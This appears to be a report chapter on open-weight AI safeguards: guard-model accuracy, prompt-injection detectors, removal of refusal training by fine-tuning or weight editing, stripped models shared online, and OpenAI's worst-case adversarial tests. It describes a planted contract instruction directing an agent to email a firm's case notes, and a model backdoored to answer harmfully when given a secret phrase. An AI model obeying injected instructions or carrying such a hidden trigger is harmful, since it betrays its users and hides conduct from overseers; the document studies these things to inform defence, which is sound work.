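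## Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard: filters run by the app builder

When a company runs an open-weight model for customers, as the clinic does with its patient chatbot, the company, not the customers, controls the content filter. A homework helper for children could work the same way.

Several developers publish guard models, so the company doesn't have to build its own filter. Meta's Llama Guard checks text against a list of harms that Meta chose and trained it to recognise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever rules the deployer writes. Both are open-weight, so the clinic can run either on its own servers without sending patients' messages elsewhere.

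### Llama Guard's fixed list of harms

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described the first version, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and answers as safe or as belonging to one of six categories, such as criminal planning or sexual content. Only 89 of the prompts concerned suicide and self-harm, which would be the clinic's main worry.

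For each check, the deployer's software gives Llama Guard a list of categories with descriptions, the conversation, the required output format, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's answer. Llama Guard then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. The probability it gives to "unsafe" can serve as a score. A deployer could block everything above a chosen score, and would set that threshold lower for stricter filtering.

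Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, has 12 billion weights and also checks images. It runs on a single graphics processor, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces Meta's documentation, lists 14 categories. One covers specialised medical, legal or financial advice, which is a poor fit for a clinic whose chatbot is meant to discuss medicines. The clinic could probably leave that category out, since Inan and colleagues trained the original Llama Guard to ignore categories missing from its instructions. They also had some success adding new categories by describing them in the instructions, without further training.

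The deployer also has to decide whether to filter the user's input, the chatbot's output, or both. If a patient asks how many of her tablets would be fatal, an input filter would block the question. An output filter would block the chatbot's answer only if it were dangerous, so the patient might get a kind reply and a helpline number. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering prevented more violations than output filtering but also led to more refusals.

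Meta acknowledges that Llama Guard 4 may lack the current facts needed to judge defamation or false claims about elections, and that hostile prompts may trick it. Meta also reports that in English tests, the guard caught 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones.

### gpt-oss-safeguard's written policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, both fine-tuned from its gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a written policy and the text to judge. It writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. The deployer can read both and decides how to act on them.

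The clinic's policy might allow the chatbot to explain a prescribed dose and to talk about suicidal feelings, but not to say how much of a medicine would kill someone. If a nurse noticed that the filter was blocking questions about missed doses, she could rewrite the rule that afternoon. With a conventional classifier, someone would have to collect new examples and retrain it. OpenAI also suggests uses that have little to do with safety, such as finding fake product reviews.

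However, the deployer must write the policy. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so its testers had to supply their own. A badly written policy could make a good model perform poorly.

Reasoning also takes time and hardware. The larger version needs an H100, an expensive data-centre processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, which recommends the smaller one where speed matters. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant messages, and its own internal version of the reasoning model checks only those. Sometimes it does so in the background so that users don't have to wait. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing power in some of the company's recent launches.

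OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6% on a test that applied several policies at once. These scores understate accuracy on a single policy, because a result counted as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score about 47%. The larger general-purpose gpt-oss model scored 32.5% on the same test, so the extra training helped.

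The written reasoning is useful for finding mistakes, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. The nurse should therefore treat it only as a clue to why the filter blocked a message.

### How much guard models catch

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, ran the broadest independent comparison, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three works for a company that sells guards. Their test of user requests contained 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones, all chosen to be clear-cut. The table gives results for five open-weight models. Waibl and colleagues tested the larger gpt-oss model, which is not a guard, by asking it whether each prompt was harmful.

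| Model | Harmful requests caught | Self-harm requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting) | 94.9% | 91.0% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 93.4% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 86.5% | 0.0% | 0.51 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 64.2% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 36.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 s |

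Based on these figures, the clinic should not choose Llama Guard 4, which missed more than a third of the self-harm requests. It caught 82.3% of harmful answers, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 90.2%. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard did better still and was faster than both.

Price is hardly an obstacle to using these filters. With the hosted services that Waibl and colleagues used, checking 10,000 requests would cost about 50 cents with Llama Guard 4 and 80 cents with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. A clinic that insists on using its own servers would have to pay for hardware instead.

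The delay a guard adds matters more. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis ran with NVIDIA, calls a guard "a tax on every request". An input check can often run while the main model is working, but an output filter may have to hold back the answer until its check finishes.

The false-alarm figures in the table are probably too low. Zero errors on 300 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, and real customers also send messages that are not clear-cut. *Exstill* (2026), which presents two competing guards, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and two Qwen3Guard models wrongly flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless items in its own test. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 6.8% but was much worse at detecting harm. The gap between almost 0% and almost 30% is too large to be chance, and most likely reflects how tricky the harmless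 items were and how each test defined harm.

Test results for ShieldGemma, Google's guard, depend heavily on how the test defines harm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared guards on six public test sets and found that the 9-billion-weight ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items, while Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it missed most of the harms in one of the broader sets. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models and found that the ShieldGemma models had the opposite fault, often flagging safe text. A deployer therefore learns more from testing guards on a few hundred of its own customers' messages than from a general ranking.

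Most of these tests use plain requests, but a customer who wants a forbidden answer can disguise the request as role-play or put it in code. Waibl and colleagues also tested disguised requests, though not on Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, caught 90.5% of these attempts but also flagged 15.9% of harmless requests in the same disguises. Seventeen of the 19 systems caught less than half of the requests drawn as pictures in keyboard characters. A guard therefore protects better against customers who ask directly than against those prepared to try many disguises.

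### Weaker protection in other languages

The same filter can protect patients less well in some languages than in others. In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe answers in English but 43% across seven other languages, including Hindi and Spanish. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its guard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi.

Many comparisons use the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of harmful items that the guard catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are right:

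F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

According to *OpenGuardrails* (2025), Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 66.4 in English and 46.8 in Arabic on a set of translated answers. A Qwen3Guard model with 4 billion weights scored 79.3 and 78.6, so a filter doesn't have to perform much worse in Arabic.

Very small guards may lose the most accuracy outside English. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) tested two versions of Llama Guard 3 on 100 simple unsafe prompts. Based on its scores, both versions caught 98 in English, but in Bengali the 8-billion-weight version caught 91 and the 1-billion-weight version caught 61. The smaller version is attractive to deployers with modest hardware, and testing only in English would not reveal the difference.

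The results for African languages are worse. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in ten of them, including Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. Native speakers checked that the scenarios made sense locally and labelled the prompts. Nearly half of the guard models had F1 scores of 53.1% or less. About half the prompts were unsafe, so these guards did little better than guessing. General-purpose models did better than the guards. Small guards trained on the new data were competitive with models up to 30 times larger, which suggests that much of the problem is a shortage of suitable examples.

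OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but only on exam questions in a chat setting, and the results don't show how well it applies a policy. The smaller model answered 80.7% of the questions correctly in French and 52.6% in Yoruba, so a clinic in Nigeria should test it before relying on it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even if a filter scores well on tests, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose the clinic's chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which was Llama Guard 4's false-alarm rate in the test by Waibl and colleagues.

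| | Filter flags | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless messages | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |

The filter raises 244 alarms, of which 45 (about 18%) are correct. The other 199 are for messages from patients who did nothing wrong. Most alarms are false because harmless messages are so common that 2% of them far outnumber 90% of the harmful ones.

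Published scores tend not to show this. This filter would have an F1 score of about 94% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, but about 31% on the clinic's messages. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports a milder version of the effect. About 17% of the answers in its test were unsafe, and its guard raised 1,482 false alarms and missed 360 unsafe answers.

The share of correct alarms rises quickly when harm is more common. In ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a public chatbot demo, about 7% of the prompts are toxic. At that rate, about 77% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. Harmful messages are probably much rarer at a clinic than in an anonymous public demo, so a clinic should expect a smaller share of correct alarms.

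This affects whether a deployer keeps the filter on. Patients may complain about false alarms, but the deployer may never find out what a correct alarm prevented. A manager who looks only at complaints would conclude that the filter is mostly a nuisance.

A better comparison is between running the filter and having none. The filter stops 45 harmful messages but raises 199 false alarms, or about 4.4 for each harmful message it stops. It is worth keeping if letting a harmful message through is more than 4.4 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That is an easy decision for the clinic, where the harm might be a lethal dose and the false alarm a request to phone a nurse, but it may not be for an app that writes birthday poems.

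Hu made a similar calculation for general-purpose models used as filters. When at most 5% of messages were harmful and both kinds of error counted equally, the best choice was a model that missed 54% of harmful content, because it raised few false alarms. A deployer who cares only about the number of errors may therefore reasonably prefer a weak filter. When a miss counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the calculation favoured models that caught more harmful content.

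The clinic can also make false alarms less harmful. It could send flagged conversations to a nurse instead of blocking them, which is feasible for 244 messages but not for 10,000. Or it could follow OpenAI in having a slower reasoning model recheck only the flagged conversations. If that model cleared 179 of the 199 false alarms and mistakenly cleared 2 of the 45 correct ones, 43 of the remaining 63 alarms (68%) would be correct. These numbers are invented, and the gain would be smaller if both models tended to make the same mistakes.

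### Screens for hidden instructions

The user has more reason to want a filter when it protects her own data from someone else, as with prompt injection. Suppose the law firm uses a local agent, a model that can open files and send emails on its own, to review a contract from the other side's lawyers. Those lawyers have hidden an instruction in the contract for the agent to email them the firm's notes on the case.

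Llama Guard might not help, because a request to send a file isn't violent, sexual or obviously criminal. Specialised detectors look for text written to give the model orders. Waibl and colleagues tested several on two public collections with 462 attacks and 1,766 harmless prompts. PIGuard, a detector small enough to run locally, caught 92.1% of the attacks and flagged 0.3% of the harmless prompts. It usually took about 0.03 seconds, but longer on long texts.

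Lakera Guard caught slightly more, 95.6%, but flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues used it as a hosted service, so the firm would have to send its contracts to another company to use it the same way. Both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised very few false alarms but caught less than 62% of the attacks. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, partly because their instructions were to look for harm rather than injected orders.

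PIGuard's result is good enough to make it worth installing, but the firm would still need limits on the agent's tools. The test used fixed prompts and didn't involve agents. A real attacker can download an open-weight detector and rewrite the instruction until it passes. Even without rewriting, an attacker who sends ten different documents, each with a 7.9% chance of getting through, will more likely than not get at least one through, if the chances are independent.

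Other guards check what an agent is doing. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measured how often these guards changed their verdict when the language changed. The least stable, a small Nemotron model from NVIDIA, changed its verdict in 10.8% of cases in Swahili and 11.1% in Amharic, although some of these changes may be ordinary noise. It shifted towards blocking in those languages, which would interrupt the user's work more than expose her data. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, showed no such shift in any group of languages.

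### Which deployers have a reason to install one

It is hard to say how many companies that offer open-weight models to customers use any guard model. Artificial Analysis describes guards as an essential safety layer across AI deployments but gives no count. OpenAI names the chat platform Discord among the early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard, which shows interest but not regular use. Download figures wouldn't settle the question, because they don't distinguish a student who tries a guard once from a company that runs it on every message. Since the common inference tools come without a content filter, some small deployers probably have none because they never thought to add one.

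When a deployer does install a guard, it most helps customers who don't want the harmful answer or would regret getting it, such as patients in crisis and children. A homework helper for ten-year-olds could use gpt-oss-safeguard with a policy that also blocks gambling tips and horror stories, which Llama Guard 4's categories don't cover. The guard also protects the deployer, since parents would blame the company for what its chatbot told their children. It protects people outside the app less, because a customer who wants help with a scam can run a model without the guard.

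The filters protect these people only if the deployer wants to protect them. The clinic has reason to put up with 199 false alarms, and the law firm has reason to screen its contracts. A company that sells a companion chatbot without limits has no such reason, so the model's refusal training is the only remaining safeguard against harmful requests.

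## Llama: removing refusals and sharing the result

Unlike a wrapper guardrail, refusal training is part of the model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them by training the model further or editing the numbers directly. Researchers have measured how much effort it takes to remove refusals this way from several generations of Meta's Llama models, and people have since shared thousands of models that no longer refuse.

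### Ten harmful examples

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune by uploading examples to its servers. The developers of both models had trained them to refuse harmful requests.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then tested it on 330 other harmful requests, based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answers got the worst score.

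| Harmful training examples | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 91.8% |

Training on ten examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. For Llama 2, it took only five small adjustments of the weights. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had not just memorised a few forbidden answers. Qi and colleagues concluded that refusal training makes relatively superficial changes to a model. It teaches the model to decline but leaves in place most of what the model needs to answer.

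Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing. As the host, OpenAI could then tighten its checks on uploaded training data, which had flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. It could also add examples of refusals to whatever a customer uploaded. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to the harmful examples, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Meta had no way to make someone fine-tuning Llama 2 at home include such refusals.

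Even a host's checks can miss training data that weakens a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten training examples with no harmful content, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged them. Fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate to 87.3%.

### Refusals lost by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though not as much. After training on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, Llama 2 gave the worst kind of answer to 16.1% of the harmful requests, up from 0.3%. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Training on Dolly, another harmless set, raised the rate to 12.1% for Llama 2 and 23.9% for GPT-3.5.

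A company like the one behind the homework helper, for example, might fine-tune a Llama model on thousands of school exercises to make it a better tutor. The tutor may then start to answer requests that it used to decline, even though the exercises are harmless and nobody at the company wants to weaken the refusals. For an honest deployer, refusals may therefore be less dependable than a filter, because they can weaken without anyone noticing, while a filter stays on until somebody switches it off.

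The company can protect itself by testing the model with the same harmful requests before and after training. It can also mix refusals into the training data, though this only partly worked for Qi and colleagues. When they trained GPT-3.5 on the Alpaca dataset, adding refusals lowered its rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to about 20%. A separate guard model would be unaffected by the training and could catch some of the remaining harmful answers.

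Testing a model is less reassuring when it comes from a stranger. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 that gave the worst kind of answer to only 4.2% of plain requests, but to 63.3% of requests that included a secret phrase. A company that didn't know the phrase would probably have judged the model safe.

### The gap grows with the model

A model that answers every harmful request does little damage if its answers are wrong. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured both compliance with harmful requests and knowledge in models whose refusals had been removed. The researchers, at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights.

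They removed refusals in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and by editing the weights directly. The largest model was too big for them to edit, so they only fine-tuned it. They then took two measurements:

- Compliance is the share of dangerous questions that a model answers instead of refusing. The biology set had 283 questions about biological weapons.
- Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge.

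Multiplying the two gives a rough score for what Dombrowski and colleagues call effective dangerous capabilities. The safety gap is the difference between a model's score without safeguards and its score with them.

Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while the versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy in biology, which rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If every original complied with 5% of the questions and every modified version with 95%, the difference in compliance multiplied by accuracy would be 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.50, for the smallest model and about 0.77 for the largest.

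A developer who tested only the safeguarded models would miss this growth, because those models scored close to zero at every size. Some developers now run worst-case tests for this reason.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the numbers. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, but they studied only these two families. The accuracy test offers four choices, so guessing would score about 25%. Correcting for guesses would make the gap grow faster, from about 0.36 to 0.72. On the other hand, passing a quiz on harmless biology is much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their score may be too high if models are less accurate on the dangerous questions than on the harmless ones.

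They also tested whether removing refusals made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Direct editing had almost no effect, so a person who wants a model without refusals doesn't have to accept a worse one.

### Ten minutes in 2026

These experiments took some expertise, but people have since automated the work. In May 2026, the Financial Times used a free tool to remove the refusals from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware (story carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). The altered model answered questions that the original refused, including one about a deadly poison. In tests by the Financial Times and the AI safety company Alice, a version of Google's Gemma 3 stripped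 of its guardrails wrote code to steal credit card details.

The test shows that a newspaper could do this quickly, but not how often the altered model would have complied. Llama 3.3 may also have been an easy target. Dombrowski and colleagues found that, before they altered it, its 70-billion-weight version complied with dangerous questions far more often than the other Llama 3 models did. Still, Google told the newspaper that this kind of editing is a known challenge for all open models, and the tool's maker said he had removed Gemma 4's refusals within 90 minutes of its release. Meta declined to comment.

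*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested modified copies that other people had already made and shared. Twenty of them complied at least partly with 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The unmodified models complied more often than most of the originals in the Llama 3 study. This is probably because partial answers counted as compliance and the requests covered a broader range, including election disinformation and ways to evade regulations.

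Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often, once their refusals were removed, as models five times their size, which fits the Llama 3 results. Removing refusals can work on a model of any size, but a larger model can provide more information afterward.

*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese model, complied with every harmful request in Anthropic's tests after being stripped of its safeguards. A commercial chat service says that a stripped model it commissioned refuses 2.2% of requests, and the uploader of a stripped GLM-5.3 says that it refuses 7.5% of harmful ones. Both are promoting their own models, so they have a reason to advertise low numbers, and they probably used different questions. A common test would make such figures comparable. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes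 one, TamperBench, which runs the same attacks on different open-weight models.

### Counting stripped copies

Most people who use a stripped model don't need to make it. They can download one from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Sokhansanj's peer-reviewed count found 8,608 such models there in September 2025, with 43.1 million downloads. Other counts cover different things:

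- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced how models descended from one another and looked for any that lacked safeguards.
- 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, separated newly stripped models from repackaged ones, which other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers.
- The news site Transformer reported in November 2026 on models whose tags marked them as stripped. 何 summarised its findings.

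| Source | Date | What the source counted | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Models with keywords that suggest missing safeguards | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| Lin and colleagues | August 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 | – |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Newly stripped models | 3,471 | – |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repackaged copies of stripped models | 8,164 | – |
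| Tool's maker, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one removal tool | over 3,500 | 13 million |
| Transformer, in 何 | July 2026 | Models with tags that mark them as stripped | over 6,500 | – |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count many models several times. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models that still refuse. Lin and colleagues included base models, which developers release before any refusal training. One of these had more than 19 million downloads. The most useful figure is probably the 3,471 from 10a Labs, because 10a Labs tried to count each removal of refusals once. But it relied on an AI classifier, and nobody checked a sample by hand.

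As with Ollama, download counts don't show how many people use the models, and Sokhansanj had no download figures for 837 of them. A single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads at the time, almost as many as all the stripped models in the study combined.

The supply of stripped models has grown quickly. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 new ones a month before an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts that had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Some of the increase might have happened without the tool, but by early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new stripped models.

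### What Hugging Face takes down

Hugging Face's content policy bans models developed or distributed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to 何. In early October 2026, the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same uploader, advertised as unrestricted, stayed up.

In this case, the advertised purpose seems to have mattered more than the missing refusals. That distinction is workable for a site with millions of models, but an uploader can easily evade it by deleting the word "offensive" from the description and leaving the weights unchanged. Lin and colleagues read the policy more strictly and treat uploading models without safeguards as a breach. They add that Hugging Face doesn't screen for such models and acts only when users report them.

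Removing a stripped model also doesn't remove its copies. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models in their study had spread to five other platforms. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each newly stripped model 2.4 times on average, often under different accounts. Three accounts had produced 52% of the repackaged copies, so action against a few accounts could reach many models at once. But 10a Labs reports that after one of those accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, copies of its models continued to circulate.

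Hugging Face has a stronger reason to act when a model file contains malware that can harm the person who downloads it. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned nearly 3.3 million public model pages and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. At least four had names describing them as stripped or uncensored. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but one of the files was still available through Ollama, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Five models are a tiny share of the thousands on offer, but someone who downloads a stripped copy from an unknown account takes a risk that the original developer's file doesn't carry.

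### Licence terms that disappear

Some open-weight licences prohibit harmful uses, but these terms often disappear as people modify and re-upload a model. Each person who publishes a modified version has to state the restrictions again, and many don't. Xu, Ye and Zhou (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined more than 2.1 million model pages on Hugging Face. They found that evidence of the restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps, where each step is one model derived from another. At that rate, about 59% would remain after one step and 20% after three. Beyond seven steps, at least 80% of models had too little public information to tell what restrictions applied.

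Licences are lost even more often when a developer builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for AI models, which may ban uses such as surveillance, were kept in only 4.2% of these cases.

A missing notice mainly affects people who would have obeyed it. The company behind the homework helper might choose a model three steps removed from the original and never learn that the original licence prohibits some of its planned uses. Someone who wants to write malware would ignore the terms anyway. Other businesses could find the terms but have little reason to look. Lin and colleagues found licence breaches involving at least a quarter of the models behind the web applications they studied.

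### Legitimate uses

Not everyone who downloads a stripped copy means harm. A security team testing its employer's network may need a model that will write attack code. The law firm could have a similar problem if a cautious model refused to summarise violent evidence in a criminal case. For these users, a refusal is a mistake, and removing it harms nobody.

The maker of the removal tool says most demand comes from legitimate research. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Alan Woodward, a security expert who worries about these models, also accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. The AI researcher Andrew Arditi wants users to be able to adapt a model to their needs without removing every safeguard. That would suit the law firm, which needs its model to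 discuss violence but not to help with malware.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended stripped models. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. A classifier marked 25% of all the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A document tool might use a stripped model only to avoid pointless refusals, so "ambiguous" probably covers many harmless projects. Serious criminals have little reason to publish their code, so the 25% may not reflect how people use these models in private.

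Evidence about private use is mostly anecdotal, because nobody can monitor a model on someone else's computer. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions people who said they had used stripped models to make pornography, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. Such claims show that some people with violent aims are interested in these models, but not how many or whether the answers helped them.

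### The cheapest way round a safeguard

A safeguard deters someone only if every way round it costs more than the answer is worth to them. A person who wants a program that steals passwords, and whose model refuses to write one, has at least three options. He can remove the refusals himself, download a copy that someone else has stripped, or switch to another model that will answer. Only the cheapest option matters:

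the safeguard deters him if min(cost of removing, cost of downloading, cost of switching) > value of the answer to him

The costs include time, skill, the risk of malware and any loss of quality. Making refusals harder to remove raises only the first cost.

Sharing a model with its refusals removed spares other people the work of removing them. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people want something that a new model refuses to provide, and no other available model is an adequate substitute. A novice would need 20 hours to learn how to remove the refusals, while a specialist would need one hour. Once someone shares a copy without the refusals, anyone can find it and get it running in half an hour.

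| Group | People | Most time they would spend | Before anyone shares a copy | After the specialist shares one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 700 | 10 minutes | Deterred | Deterred |
| Interested novices | 250 | 2 hours | Deterred | Get the answer |
| Determined novices | 49 | 30 hours | Get the answer | Get the answer |
| Specialist | 1 | 30 hours | Gets the answer | Gets the answer |

The specialist spends one hour on her copy. After she shares it, the number of people who get around the refusals rises from 50 to 300, and the determined novices save 19.5 hours each.

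If the developer made removal ten times slower, a novice would need 200 hours and the specialist 10. Without sharing, only the specialist would now succeed. But she would still be willing to do it, and once she shared the result, the total would be 300 again. The delay would be useful, but judging by the 90 minutes for Gemma 4, it may be short. To lower the final number, the developer would have to make removal too much work for everyone who might share the result, which is the aim of research on tamper-resistant training.

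The third option, switching, limits even that. Someone who wants convincing phishing emails may be satisfied with an older model already available without refusals, such as the base model with 19 million downloads. Refusals on a new model therefore matter most for tasks that only the new model can do. Someone who wants to break into a well-defended network is more likely to need the new model than someone who wants to write spam.

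Hosting sites can make stripped models harder to download. If removals and stricter searches raised the time needed to find a copy from half an hour to three hours, the 250 interested novices would be deterred again. Some evidence suggests that convenience matters this much. 10a Labs found that developers were publishing about 30 new applications for stripped models a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise accelerated in mid-2025, as Ollama made such models easier to install and months before the new tool multiplied the supply. The timing suggests that easy installation mattered more than the number of models available, though it doesn't prove that Ollama caused the rise.

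Copies with the refusals removed are easy to find for now. After members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of them in April 2026, one congressman said such software was readily available on "kind of the black market". WYSU (2026) pointed out that people can get it from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are ordinary websites.

### Users who never look for a stripped copy

One reply is that most people never search for a stripped model, so refusals remain mostly effective. The figures support the first part of this claim. Sokhansanj's 8,608 models were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million on Hugging Face, and their combined downloads barely exceeded those of one popular model. In the invented example, 700 of the 1,000 people gave up even after the copy became available.

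Refusals are useful to many of these people. A teenager who asks about self-harm late at night may not look further after a refusal, and someone angry at a neighbour may calm down before finding another model. Even a refusal that is easy to remove may be enough to stop an impulsive user.

The reply is weaker for planned harm. Few people would spend an evening looking for a stripped copy, but they probably include a large share of those who intend to poison someone or attack a company. Counting users therefore makes refusals look more protective than they are. A more useful figure would be the share of serious misuse that comes from people who would have stopped at the first refusal, but nobody has measured it.

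Some users also get a stripped model without looking for one, because they use an app built on it. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications, many of them for erotic role-play, that ran on models without safeguards. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 110 mentioned the messaging service Telegram, where a user can talk to a model without installing anything.

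A company that runs such a model for others is at least easier to find than a laptop owner. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* recommends placing legal obligations on companies that host models and testing, before release, how well a model's refusals resist removal. The legal obligations could protect a chatbot app's customers and the people those customers might harm.

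## gpt-oss and Inkling: release decisions that assume safeguards will be removed

If strangers are likely to remove a model's refusals soon after release, its developer can't rely on those refusals when deciding whether to publish the weights. The developer has to consider what the model could do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran worst-case tests, in which it removed its own safeguards and measured what the model could then do. Thinking Machines did the same before releasing Inkling, its first model, in July 2026.

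### How OpenAI attacked its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported the company's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. Developers had tended to report how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because a determined attacker would alter it first.

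The researchers imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To simulate the attacker, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its trainer wants, on the systems that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

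Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it worse at general science questions. The researchers then tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. In biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, some of it aimed at laboratory troubleshooting, where the model was furthest behind human experts. In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges from public competitions.

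### Biology and hacking results

OpenAI judged the results by two standards. One was the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help they would not otherwise have had in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 below High, so it used o3 as a reference point. The other standard was what existing open-weight models could do.

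The table compares the specially trained gpt-oss with human experts on four biology tests, using expert scores that OpenAI and Wallace et al. published. A "strong expert" is one who did better than about 80% of the experts tested.

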